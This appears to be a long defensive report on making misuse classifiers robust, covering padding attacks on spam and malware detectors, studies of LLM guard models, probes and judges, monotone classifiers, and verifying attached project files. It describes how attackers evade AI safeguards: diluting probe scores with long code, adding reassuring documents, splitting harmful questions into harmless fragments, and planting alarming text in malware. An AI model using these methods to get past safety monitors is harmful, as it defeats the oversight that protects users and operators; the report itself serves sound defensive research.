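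In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available pieces of harmless code. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers who could use all of the code succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had learned to discount only the particular additions used to harden them. Every new harmless app gives attackers more code to try, so a company that relies on retraining has to keep collecting such code and testing it before attackers do.

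## Whether the findings carry over to language-model classifiers

The older spam and malware detectors mostly score an item by its features, and harmless features can usually lower the score. AI companies now screen requests with a different kind of classifier, built on language models. Some are general-purpose models that are given a policy and a request, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Guard models, also called guardrails, are language models trained specifically to do this screening. Probes are small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a request.

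None of these has a fixed list of features, and they can use the relation between an item and its context. Suppose someone asks for flaws in a bank's login server and attaches the manual for a thermostat. A filter that adds up words would count the manual's harmless vocabulary in the request's favour, but a language model can recognize that the manual is unrelated. It can also discount an excuse, which may be why claims of authorization didn't help the students in the cyber defense competition. But a language model also processes the attacker's text as language, so a sentence can work as an argument or even as an instruction.

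### What a detector gains from context

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that relies on such relations. It looks for prompt injections in web pages, emails and other text, and deletes the sentences it flags before an AI agent reads the text.

The detector uses an encoder φ, a program that turns a text into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning. If q is the user's query and s is the text that the agent retrieved, the detector describes each sentence s_j by two sets of numbers:

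φ(s_j) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without s_j).

The detector gives a small neural network two inputs for each sentence. The first represents the sentence alone. The second represents how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the query and the text, which indicates how well it fits there. The network uses both to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and the detector flags the sentence if that probability is above 0.5.

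The researchers also tested versions that lacked either the query or the surrounding text. The table shows the results on AgentDyn, a set of long, complicated agent tasks.

| What the detector receives | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, fixed wording | Successful attacks, reworded to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Sentence, query and surrounding text | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
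| Sentence and surrounding text | 28.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Sentence and query | 16.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Context helped mostly by keeping the detector from deleting harmless sentences. Without the surrounding text, the detector deleted so much that the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. Slightly fewer attacks also succeeded.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes the full detector delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent, but the agent then completed only 23.3% of the tasks. Chance variation may therefore be about as large as some of the gaps in the table. On AgentDojo, a simpler set of tasks, the three versions of the detector differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on any measure.

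To test robustness, Liu and colleagues had a language model reword the malicious instructions over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. This raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0.0% to 8.0%. Training the detector with a 5% weight on paraphrased attacks brought that rate back to 0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, that share fell to 3.3%.

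The rewording did not change the surrounding text, so these tests don't measure the effect of added reassurance. The attacker in a prompt injection also controls less of the input than a misuser does. The user, who is the victim, writes the query, and most of the surrounding text comes from someone else. A person who asks an AI system for help with a break-in writes the query and chooses all the attachments.

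### When harmless documents change the verdict

The closest controlled test comes from She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* They gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. Three of the guardrails were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models prompted to do the same job.

Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across guardrails. About 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. A single passage caused many of the changes, and further passages added few. Passages on random subjects changed fewer verdicts for three of the guardrails but more for the other two.

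The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests, chosen because they resemble dangerous ones. About 14% of the verdicts changed, and most of the changes corrected a false alarm. The passages therefore acted much like a higher threshold, lowering both false positives and recall. The researchers suggest that the guardrails may associate encyclopedia text with safe content, or that they may default to "safe" when a more complicated input makes them uncertain. Only under the first explanation would the passages make a request look harmless, as a manual is meant to do.

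This effect is much smaller than in the Android experiments, where even code chosen at random got most of the malware through. But the Wikipedia passages were not chosen to fool a guardrail. In the email-agent test, selected words worked better than random emails, so an attacker who chose the text carefully might do better here too.

Simple fixes didn't help much. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Having one of the OpenAI models reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by about half a percentage point.

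Other judges barely react to context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them short notes that explained slang, local references or recent events in a request. On one set of prompts in four languages, the verdicts stayed the same more than 70% of the time, and irrelevant notes had little effect on accuracy. This doesn't contradict the Wikipedia result, since the notes were much shorter and changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in an overall accuracy figure.

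The same judges also adjusted too little to a new policy. When Alloula and colleagues altered the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when more than 15% should have changed. An operator's instruction to be lenient towards well-documented projects may therefore have little effect on such a judge. In that case, neither attackers with faked documents nor honest users with real ones would benefit much.

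*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety judges and found that susceptibility to manipulation also varied widely among them. The judge studied most closely was easier to manipulate on a task that needed overall judgment than on one with a clear rule.

### Long inputs

Harmless text can also hide a harmful request simply by outnumbering it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the problem at Google DeepMind. The simplest probe gives every token, or word fragment, a score and takes the average:

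score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j,

where x_j holds the model's internal numbers for token j, w holds the probe's learned weights, and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose a probe flags a request when its average token score is above zero. A request with 50 tokens that score 4 and 50 that score −0.1 averages 1.95, so the probe flags it. If the requester adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that also score −0.1, the average drops to about −0.1 and the probe misses the request. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would give 4 in both cases, assuming the added code doesn't change the scores of the original tokens.

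Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing harmful cybersecurity requests before, between or after whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks among repositories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest short stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
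| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The short and long attacks were different requests, so small differences between the two columns mean little. The large differences are hard to explain except by the length or content of the added code. On the long attacks, both averaging probes failed almost completely and the smallest Gemini model failed more than half the time, while the others performed adequately. Google used these findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

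Looking for the single worst spot in a prompt makes false alarms more likely, because a million tokens provide many chances for one. One probe that relied too heavily on the highest score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

Stories may have a similar effect at much shorter lengths. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected some of the mistakes made by their small guard model (0.3 billion parameters). It missed several harmful requests set inside elaborate fiction, and the researchers write that the length and sophistication of the narratives "appear to dilute the harm signal". They give no rates and didn't test shortened versions, so the story itself may have mattered more than its length.

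GLiGuard also made the opposite mistake, flagging someone who wanted to "charge people for a newsletter" as a possible criminal. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute such errors to individual words that sound harmful out of context. A classifier can evidently process a whole text at once and still behave rather like a keyword filter. But some of the apparent errors were due to doubtful labels in the test data, such as a request for a hit man labeled safe.

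### Assurances that the classifier could have checked

False reassurance should be easier to catch if a language model can compare a claim with the material it describes. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with models that looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. They kept the code the same and changed only the accompanying notes. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, an error the models could have found by reading the code.

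One model detected 75% of real flaws when given true notes about the operations, and 64% when given the false assurances about the same operations. In a later test of seven more models, detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. Two others weren't misled, but both tended to call almost everything vulnerable.

False alarms had no such effect. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing from repaired code, the first model's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. The models were thus more likely to examine a warning than an assurance, whereas catching attackers who fake harmless context requires more scrutiny of assurances.

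Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step made one model 12 percentage points more accurate when it was given false assurances, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. A separate check can help only if the material contains the answer, and the material rarely shows who owns a program.

Earlier results on code review conflict. According to Liu and Gao, Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 real flaws past automated reviewers by repeatedly refining the description that came with the code, although cruder descriptions sometimes raised suspicion. Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

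### What remains an inference

No published study appears to have held a harmful request fixed, changed only the project files or documentation around it, and measured how a misuse classifier responded. A study by She and colleagues held the requests fixed but added encyclopedia passages. Kramár and colleagues added code repositories but used different requests. Liu and Gao changed only the notes, but their models were judging whether code was safe, not whether a person was misusing an AI system. The claim that faked build files or manuals would get requests past a language-model classifier is therefore an inference from related studies. Operators could run this test on their own classifiers. Until they publish results, the best guide is how well each of the argument's five premises fits the newer systems.

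Reassuring context is less certain to lower the score of a language-model classifier than that of an older detector. Many verdicts don't change, some context raises suspicion, and the effect depends heavily on the classifier's design. An attacker who knows that a spam filter adds up word scores can predict the effect of adding a harmless word, but nobody can predict as confidently how adding a manual will affect a guard model's verdict.

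Attackers can supply context at least as easily as before, since an AI system accepts almost any text or file from a user. But the context may now have to fit the material it accompanies, because a language model may detect that a manual describes the wrong program.

The premise that misuse is worth the effort of faking context probably holds about as strongly as it did for spam, at least when the context is documents, because attackers can have a language model write files that fit their story. The premise is weaker when the context is source code the attacker doesn't have, because invented code won't reveal the flaws in the real program.

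The premise that the harmful part still works is clearly weaker here than for malware, because added text can change the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests to evade detection, but they also had to check that the answers were still harmful, because the rewriting could have made the requests harmless.

Finding out which context helps an attack is harder with language-model classifiers because they have no list of word weights to reconstruct, but easier because attackers can start with whatever would reassure a human reader. Attackers can also download some guard models and practise on them in private, as they did with stand-in malware detectors. None of these experiments measured how often reassuring context that fools one language-model classifier also fools another.

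## Classifiers that added content cannot reassure

Harmless padding works because a classifier scores it together with the harmful part. One remedy is to score each part of an item separately and flag the item if any part looks harmful. The classifier would then flag a message with one paragraph of spam and nine from a novel, because the novel would no longer affect the spam paragraph's score.

### Splitting emails into parts

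Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, tried this on 36,674 emails. Their filter splits a message into n parts, estimates the probability p that each part is spam, and combines the estimates:

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If one part has a probability of 0.95, the message can't score below 0.95, however innocent the rest is.

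They compared four ways of splitting. The simplest cuts the message in half. Another sorts its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail, and neutral ones. The other two make two versions of the message by comparing it mathematically with average spam and average legitimate mail.

The researchers then padded half of the spam with up to 500 words that are much more common in legitimate mail. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

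| Filter | Recall, no padding | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split by projection on the averages | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Split by subtraction of the averages | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression, no split | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes, no split | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half of the spam had no padding, a recall near 50% means that a filter missed nearly all the padded messages.

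Splitting by type of word did well because the added words go into the legitimate group and leave the spammy group unchanged. Cutting the message in half works much less well, because 500 added words are enough to fill both halves. When the researchers spread the words through the message instead of putting them at the end, this filter's recall dropped to 50.6%. Herzog and colleagues point out that words added to a segment can still lower that segment's score.

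Even the best filter did worse against an attacker who knew the training data and the chosen features and added every useful word to every spam message. Its recall fell to 74.3%, and more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate. That was still far better than logistic regression, which caught 5.7% of the spam, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated.

A detector for malicious PDF files shows the same weakness. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) built one that scores each branch of a document's internal structure and flags the file if any branch looks malicious. It was over 99.9% accurate on ordinary files. But they could not prove for even a single malicious file that it would stay flagged whatever an attacker inserted, because an attacker can add material inside a branch as well as next to it.

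### More parts, more false alarms

Judging an item by its worst part also makes honest users more likely to be flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and its mistakes on different parts are independent. A harmless item with n parts gets through only if every part does, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Parts | False positive rate at 1% per part | Rate per part that keeps the total at 1% |
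|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.005% |

A classifier's mistakes within a document tend to be correlated. The parts share a subject and a vocabulary, so a classifier that misjudges one part is more likely to misjudge the next, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer documents. The true false-alarm rate for a document with 50 parts should therefore be below 39.5%, but it can still be high, as it was for the Google DeepMind probe that relied too heavily on the highest score.

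The extra false alarms fall on the wrong people, those who provide the most context. A developer who attaches a whole project gives the classifier 200 chances to make a mistake, while someone who attaches nothing gives it one. The operator can raise the threshold for flagging each part, but with 50 parts they can allow only one false alarm in about 5,000 harmless parts, and at that threshold the classifier will also miss some harmful ones.

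### Harm spread over parts or requests

Judging parts separately works only if at least one part looks harmful by itself. If a message contains five parts that each score 0.5, and the threshold is 1.0, the filter flags none of them. A filter that added up the evidence in the whole message would reach 2.5 and flag it.

The parts may reach an AI company as separate requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe a fraud in which people used language models at every step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or for help with interview questions is innocent by itself, so only someone who sees the whole series has much chance of noticing the fraud.

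The researchers measured how hard such fragments are to recognize. They took difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity that cautious models refuse to answer, and had a model break them into smaller, harmless-looking questions. They did the same with questions that models normally answer. A classifier then had to tell the two sets of fragments apart.

Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The guard model Llama Guard reached 0.60 on the fragments, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of both raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so the fragments remained harder to classify.

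A monitor that judges a user's requests together is still vulnerable to added harmless content if it reads only the most recent requests, because enough harmless ones will push the revealing ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and have a second model judge them as a group. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B as the second model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard.

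Harmless requests can't displace more suspicious ones from such a list, but mixing in many of them still caused a large increase in false positives. Part of the reason may be that the 30 most suspicious of an honest user's 400 requests will look worse than 30 picked at random. The method also requires the operator to know which requests come from the same person, and the test used simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. Still, it is the best available way to detect harm that no single request reveals.

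### What monotone means

Judging an item by its worst part is one example of a more general property. Write an item as a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and write x ≤ x′ if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i. A classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

When features record what is present in a file, adding content can't lower any of them, so a padded file scores at least as high as the original.

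If a classifier scores each part of a text separately and uses the highest score, adding new parts can't lower the result, because making a list longer can't reduce its maximum. This guarantee doesn't hold if the classifier cuts an email in half, because added words change what each half contains and could lower the highest score.

A filter that adds up word weights is monotone if none of the weights is negative. The operator could make the small spam filter from earlier monotone by setting its negative weights to zero.

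| Message | Ordinary filter | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with words worth 1.0 and 1.5 | 2.5, flagged | 2.5, flagged |
| The same spam with two innocent words worth −1.0 each | 0.5, delivered | 2.5, flagged |
| Legitimate message with words worth 1.5 and −1.0 | 0.5, delivered | 1.5, flagged |

Padding no longer helps the spammer, but the honest sender in the last row no longer benefits from the innocent word. The operator could raise the threshold to let that message through, but would then miss some spam.

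Jorgensen and colleagues measured this drawback in a control experiment. When they made their best filter ignore everything except the spammy words, padding had no effect on it, but its recall never exceeded 75.7%.

### Why robustness requires monotonicity

Gimenez and colleagues work out what it takes to guarantee that an attacker can't clear a flag. Let M be the set of changes the attacker can make, such as adding sections to a file, and write P ≤_M P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. With φ for the features, f for the classifier and τ for the threshold, as before, a detector is robust if

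P ≤_M P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Two conditions are enough. The attacker's changes must never lower a feature, and the classifier must be monotone in the features. Then

P ≤_M P′ ⇒ φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) ⇒ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)),

so a program that starts at or above the threshold stays there.

A monotone classifier resists padding only if its features can't decrease when an attacker adds content. Adding sections to a file raises the number of sections but shrinks the share of the file that each existing section takes up, so a monotone classifier that treats a large share as suspicious can still be fooled.

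Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs. They first used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes proportions of this kind. With those features, a monotone neural network withstood every attack on 71.5% of the programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. The researchers then switched to 40 features chosen because attackers can hardly lower them. With these, the monotone network withstood every attack on every program, but its AUC was only 0.69. An ordinary network with the same 40 features also withstood every attack on every program, and its AUC was 0.90.

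In that test, most of the resistance to added content came from choosing the features carefully. The monotone network is also guaranteed to resist additions that nobody has tried yet, but it loses a lot of accuracy.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue for the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. If so, a designer who wants robustness has to accept monotonicity and can choose only which features it applies to.

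The printed proof assumes slightly more than the definition provides. It ranks programs by score and assumes that an attacker's changes never lower a robust detector's score, but the definition only requires that flagged programs stay flagged. If the threshold is 0.5, a change that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.7 satisfies the definition but breaks that step of the proof.

For the yes/no decision, the converse is secure. Let D(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it doesn't. Robustness then means exactly that

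P ≤_M P′ ⇒ D(P) ≤ D(P′).

The detector's decision is a feature that the attacker can't lower, and a classifier that outputs that feature unchanged is monotone. This doesn't help anyone build a detector, because computing the feature requires already having the detector. But the argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a language model as much as to a list of word weights.

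### Context that can clear a flag

Suppose a classifier flags a request x on its own but allows it when it comes with context c. If an attacker can supply c, then adding c to x is one of the changes in M. That change switches the decision from 1 to 0, so the classifier isn't robust. A robust classifier can therefore let context clear a flag only if attackers can't add that context.

A classifier could let a manual clear honest requests but not harmful ones if the requests themselves differ. For example, it could ignore the manual whenever someone asks for ransomware. But honest and harmful dual-use requests can be word for word the same, and then whatever clears the honest request also clears the harmful one.

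In the earlier example, 10,000 requests look alike apart from their attachments. If attachments can't make a classifier less likely to flag a request, it must flag either all 10,000 or none. Treating missing files as a warning sign doesn't solve this, because an attacker can remove the sign by attaching files.

An operator can get a similar guarantee from a language-model classifier without redesigning it, by scoring the request both alone and with its context and keeping the higher score:

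f*(x, c) = max{ f(x), f(x, c) }.

Context can then show that an innocent-looking request is harmful, but it can never lower the score below that of the request alone. This works only if the request and the context are clearly separated. Attached files are separate from the request, but people can also write reassuring material into the request itself, where it may lower f(x).

Deciding what attackers can't add takes judgment. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a digital signature, which shows who published a program. Anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one. A monotone classifier can therefore still count a trusted signature as reassuring if it treats a missing one as a warning sign, which attackers can add but not remove.

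Microsoft, however, reports that criminals have obtained trusted certificates for signing malware by impersonating registered businesses. The company's own monotone models ignore certificates. The mathematics applies if attackers can't add a piece of evidence, but whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer can change over time.

### Monotone detectors in use

Incer and colleagues assessed how easily an attacker could change each of 13 categories of feature from an earlier malware detector. They dropped those that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept those that are hard to change in at least one direction. Their training and test data came from over a million programs.

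The resulting monotone classifier caught 62% of later malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier using all the features, a drop the researchers call the "cost of security".

Microsoft put the idea into its antivirus product in late 2018. One of its first monotone models was soon blocking malware that the rest of the product had not stopped, on about 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft says such models would also stop the video-game trick that worked against Cylance.

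Microsoft acknowledges that the monotone models catch less malware overall, so it runs them alongside its ordinary ones. How much of the guarantee remains depends on how the product combines the verdicts. If a flag from a monotone model is enough to block a file, malware that the model catches stays blocked whatever the attacker adds. If the product averages the verdicts, padding that fools the ordinary models can still get the malware through despite that flag. Microsoft says that another layer of machine learning combines the verdicts, but it doesn't say whether that layer can overrule a monotone model.

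In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) at the antivirus company Kaspersky found a different advantage of monotone models. Their detectors read a log of what a program does as it runs, and each new line can only raise the score, so a program can't make up for suspicious behaviour by doing a lot of ordinary things afterwards.

With the complete log, an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998, while the best monotone model had 0.9938. This means that the ordinary model ranked about one pair of programs in 500,000 the wrong way round, and the monotone model about one in 160.

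The order reversed when the models had to score programs while they were running. An antivirus product must then stop a program as soon as its score gets too high, so each program is judged by its highest score at any point. The ordinary model's score fluctuated so much that its AUC fell to 0.51, about chance, while the monotone models did exactly as well as before. In one case a monotone model detected ransomware after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary model, which was trained only on complete logs, but it shows that monotonicity can help even when attackers add no padding.

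### MalSets

The strongest result so far is from November 2026. Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware, to prevent both the cancellation and the accumulation that let padding defeat ordinary neural networks.

MalSets gives each feature s of an app a value φⱼ(s) in each of 200 channels. Each channel then keeps only the largest value it has received, instead of adding them all up, and the score is a weighted sum of the channels:

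score = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · max φⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Suppose there are two channels, both with a weight of 1, and b is 0. A malicious app has one feature with the values 1.6 and 0.1 and another with 0.3 and 0.7. The largest values in the two channels are 1.6 and 0.7, so the app scores 2.3. Adding a harmless feature with the values 0.2 and 0.4, or a hundred like it, leaves the score at 2.3. A feature with a value of 0.9 in the second channel would raise it to 2.5.

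Keeping the maximum still lets attackers raise the channels that count in an app's favour. Ruling out negative weights removes those channels. With both measures in place, none of the five attackers got an app past the detector, including one who knew everything about MalSets and had adapted the attack to it.

The cost appears in the accuracy score F1. The table compares four designs with and without the monotone constraint, when nobody is attacking.

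| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |
| Drebin | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |

The boosted trees follow a 2018 design by Incer and colleagues, while Herzog and colleagues made the monotone versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin themselves. MalSets' relative loss is only slightly smaller than Drebin's. Its main advantage is that it starts from a much better detector, so even after the loss it beats ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

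Part of the improvement comes from reading every feature. The other detectors look only for a fixed list of 10,000 features, although 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A monotone detector can't use harmless evidence, so it depends more on finding all the harmful evidence available.

Whether the guarantee is worth almost ten points of F1 depends on how many attackers pad their malware and how well the operator can retrain. Herzog and colleagues tested the unconstrained version of MalSets against attackers who padded every malicious app, while the operator retrained on the padded apps each month. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when attackers added more than they needed, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If F1 fell linearly as padding became more common, MalSets would pull ahead only once attackers padded about 85% of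 malware, or 55% with the heavier padding. Those thresholds would be much lower for an operator who can't collect and label padded malware every month.

### Removing and replacing

Monotonicity protects only against added content. An attacker can still lower the score by removing suspicious features, and a monotone classifier may be especially sensitive to this because it relies only on those features.

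For each classifier, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of malicious PDF files that they could prove would still be flagged after any change of a given kind.

| Classifier | False positive rate | One branch deleted | Two branches deleted | Anything inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 decision trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% |
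| Trained against small insertions and deletions | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Trained against small changes and unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

The monotone classifier gives nearly perfect protection against insertion but almost none against deletion. Attackers who rearranged and deleted parts of the files, while checking that the malware still worked, eventually got every test file past it by changing no more than ten features. The classifier in the last row also protects against deletion, with some loss of protection against insertion and almost the same false positive rate. These rates come from a small and rather easy collection of files, so an operator should expect worse results.

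Replacement is harder to rule out than deletion. A malware author can swap one system function for another that does the same job, so that one count falls while another rises. Gimenez and colleagues suggest counting the two functions together, so that the swap doesn't change the total. They also built a system that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood the attacks on 96% of the malware, compared with 82% for an ordinary network, and was slightly more accurate too. But it covers only the swaps in its examples. Rewording a request to a language model is also a form of replacement, and there are far too many ways to reword a sentence to list them all.

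The guarantee also preserves only flags that the classifier would have raised without the added content, so it doesn't help when the harmful content never scored high enough to be flagged. When Chen and colleagues moved the harmful parts of 250 malicious PDFs into a harmless document, the monotone classifier recognized 48.8% of the results as malicious, while the ordinary network recognized none.

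It also doesn't protect the training data. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers haven't tampered with that data. Herzog and colleagues warn that someone could put features typical of malware into harmless apps. A detector that trains on those apps will learn to give those features less weight as signs of malware.

If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one plus some ordinary features, a monotone classifier must score it at least as high, and so can't flag the malware without flagging the harmless app too. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of malware had a harmless counterpart like this when the detector saw only the fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% did when it saw them all. Better features therefore largely solve the problem for malware. They can't solve it when two people send the same dual-use request, because the only difference between them may be a reassuring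 detail, which can't lower a monotone classifier's score.

### Planting alarming content

In a monotone classifier, added content can only raise suspicion, which helps anyone who wants to get something flagged. A report in August 2026 described malware containing alarming text meant to stop AI systems from analysing it. When a defender asks an AI model what such a file does, the text may trigger the model's safeguards and leave the defender without an answer.

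This is the reverse of the attack that monotonicity prevents. An honest user gets flagged for suspicious content written by someone who isn't present. Hugging Face's security team ran into this obstacle by accident with its genuine attack logs. A malware author can cause it deliberately with a few sentences, and a wide safety margin makes this easier because the text needs to be only mildly alarming.

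The defender can't lower a monotone classifier's score by explaining that the file is evidence from a break-in or by attaching the incident report. Judging the parts separately doesn't help either, because the alarming text will still be flagged. If the operator lets the explanation lower the score, misusers can give the same explanation. To tell defenders from misusers, the operator could use evidence that only defenders can provide, such as an identity the operator has already checked.

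## Letting only verified context lower a flag

A robust classifier can let context clear a flag only if attackers can't add that context. An operator who wants context to help honest users therefore has to verify it first, by checking that files belong to the program in the request and by checking who people are and what they have permission to do.

### What each kind of project file shows

Suppose someone submits a compiled program, asks an AI system to look for flaws in it, and attaches project files as evidence that the program is theirs.

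Working build files suggest that the requester can build the program, not just run it. But anyone can download the build files of a public project, and a language model can write plausible build files for an imaginary project in minutes. To check whether the files belong to the submitted program, the operator has to run them on the source code and compare the result with that program.

Documentation is weaker evidence, because customers have the manual and so does anyone who finds it online. Internal design notes would be more convincing, since outsiders rarely see them, but the operator has no original to compare them with. The operator can check whether the text fits the program, for instance whether the commands in the manual exist, but an attacker who has the program can pass this check by running it and describing what it does.

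Source code can be much better evidence when it isn't public. Companies that sell compiled programs often keep the source private, so someone who has it probably has some connection to the company. An attacker can easily invent source code, but it will almost never compile to exactly the same file as the original.

| Kind of file | What it suggests if genuine | Effort needed to fake it | Check against the program |
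|---|---|---|---|
| Build files | The requester can produce the program | Minutes, or none if the project is public | Run them on the source and compare the result |
| Documentation | Familiarity with the program | About a minute | Compare the text with what the program does |
| Source code | Access that outsiders may lack | None if public, very high if private | Compile it and compare the result |

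Now suppose the operator uses the strictest check. It compiles the attached source code with the attached build files and compares the result with the submitted program, bit for bit. Four kinds of requester could get these results:

| Requester | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a private project | Match, if the build is repeatable | The requester has the private source |
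| Stranger with a copy of public code | Match | The requester can download files |
| Someone who invented the project | Match | The requester compiled the invented code |
| Someone whose source doesn't fit the program | No match | The source is wrong, or the build isn't repeatable |

The match is good evidence for the owner, but a thief or a former employee who kept a copy would get the same match. The operator could get stronger evidence of ownership by asking the requester to add a random string of characters to the project's repository, the shared store where its developers keep the source, since only people with permission to change the repository could do that. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar check for cloud accounts, in which applicants run a command to show that they administer the account. Passing such a check still doesn't prove that the requester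 can authorize an attack on the finished product, because a junior contractor may be able to change the code without having that authority.

The stranger's perfect match provides no evidence about the stranger. An operator may still allow searches for flaws in public code because many defenders need them. But that is a decision about which tasks to allow, and attaching a copy of the code shouldn't make the person seem more trustworthy.

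An invented project also passes the check. If the request concerns only the invented program, finding its flaws harms nobody. The danger arises when the project is there to make a request about something else, such as a real company's server, look harmless. The operator therefore has to compare the files with the target of the request, since files that one person made together will always match each other. A server has no compiled file to compare, but its owner could show control of it by publishing a random code at its web address.

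The last case is harder to interpret, because many honest owners can't reproduce their own programs exactly. A compiled file may contain the time of compilation or the name of a folder on the developer's computer. Suppose 40% of honest owners of private programs pass the check, along with 2% of misusers, who have stolen the source. The likelihood ratios are then:

match: 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05

no match: 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.63

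A match cuts the odds of misuse to a twentieth, while a failure raises them by less than two thirds. The operator should reward a match but treat a failure much as if the requester had attached nothing. If it penalized failures heavily, attackers would stop attaching files, and the penalty would fall mostly on honest developers with untidy builds.

### Reproducible builds and signed records

Let s be the source code, e the compiler and settings, and B(s, e) the file they produce. A build is reproducible if B(s, e) is identical, bit for bit, every time. Anyone who has s and e can then test whether a program p corresponds to that source by checking whether

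B(s, e) = p.

Changing one instruction in the program makes the test fail. But rebuilding a large program can take hours, and the operator needs the right version of every tool.

A signed provenance record is quicker to check. When a build service compiles a program, it records the source and instructions it used, along with a hash of the finished file, and signs the record with a secret key. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never have the same one. The operator checks the signature, computes the hash of the submitted program and compares it with the one in the record, all in about a second.

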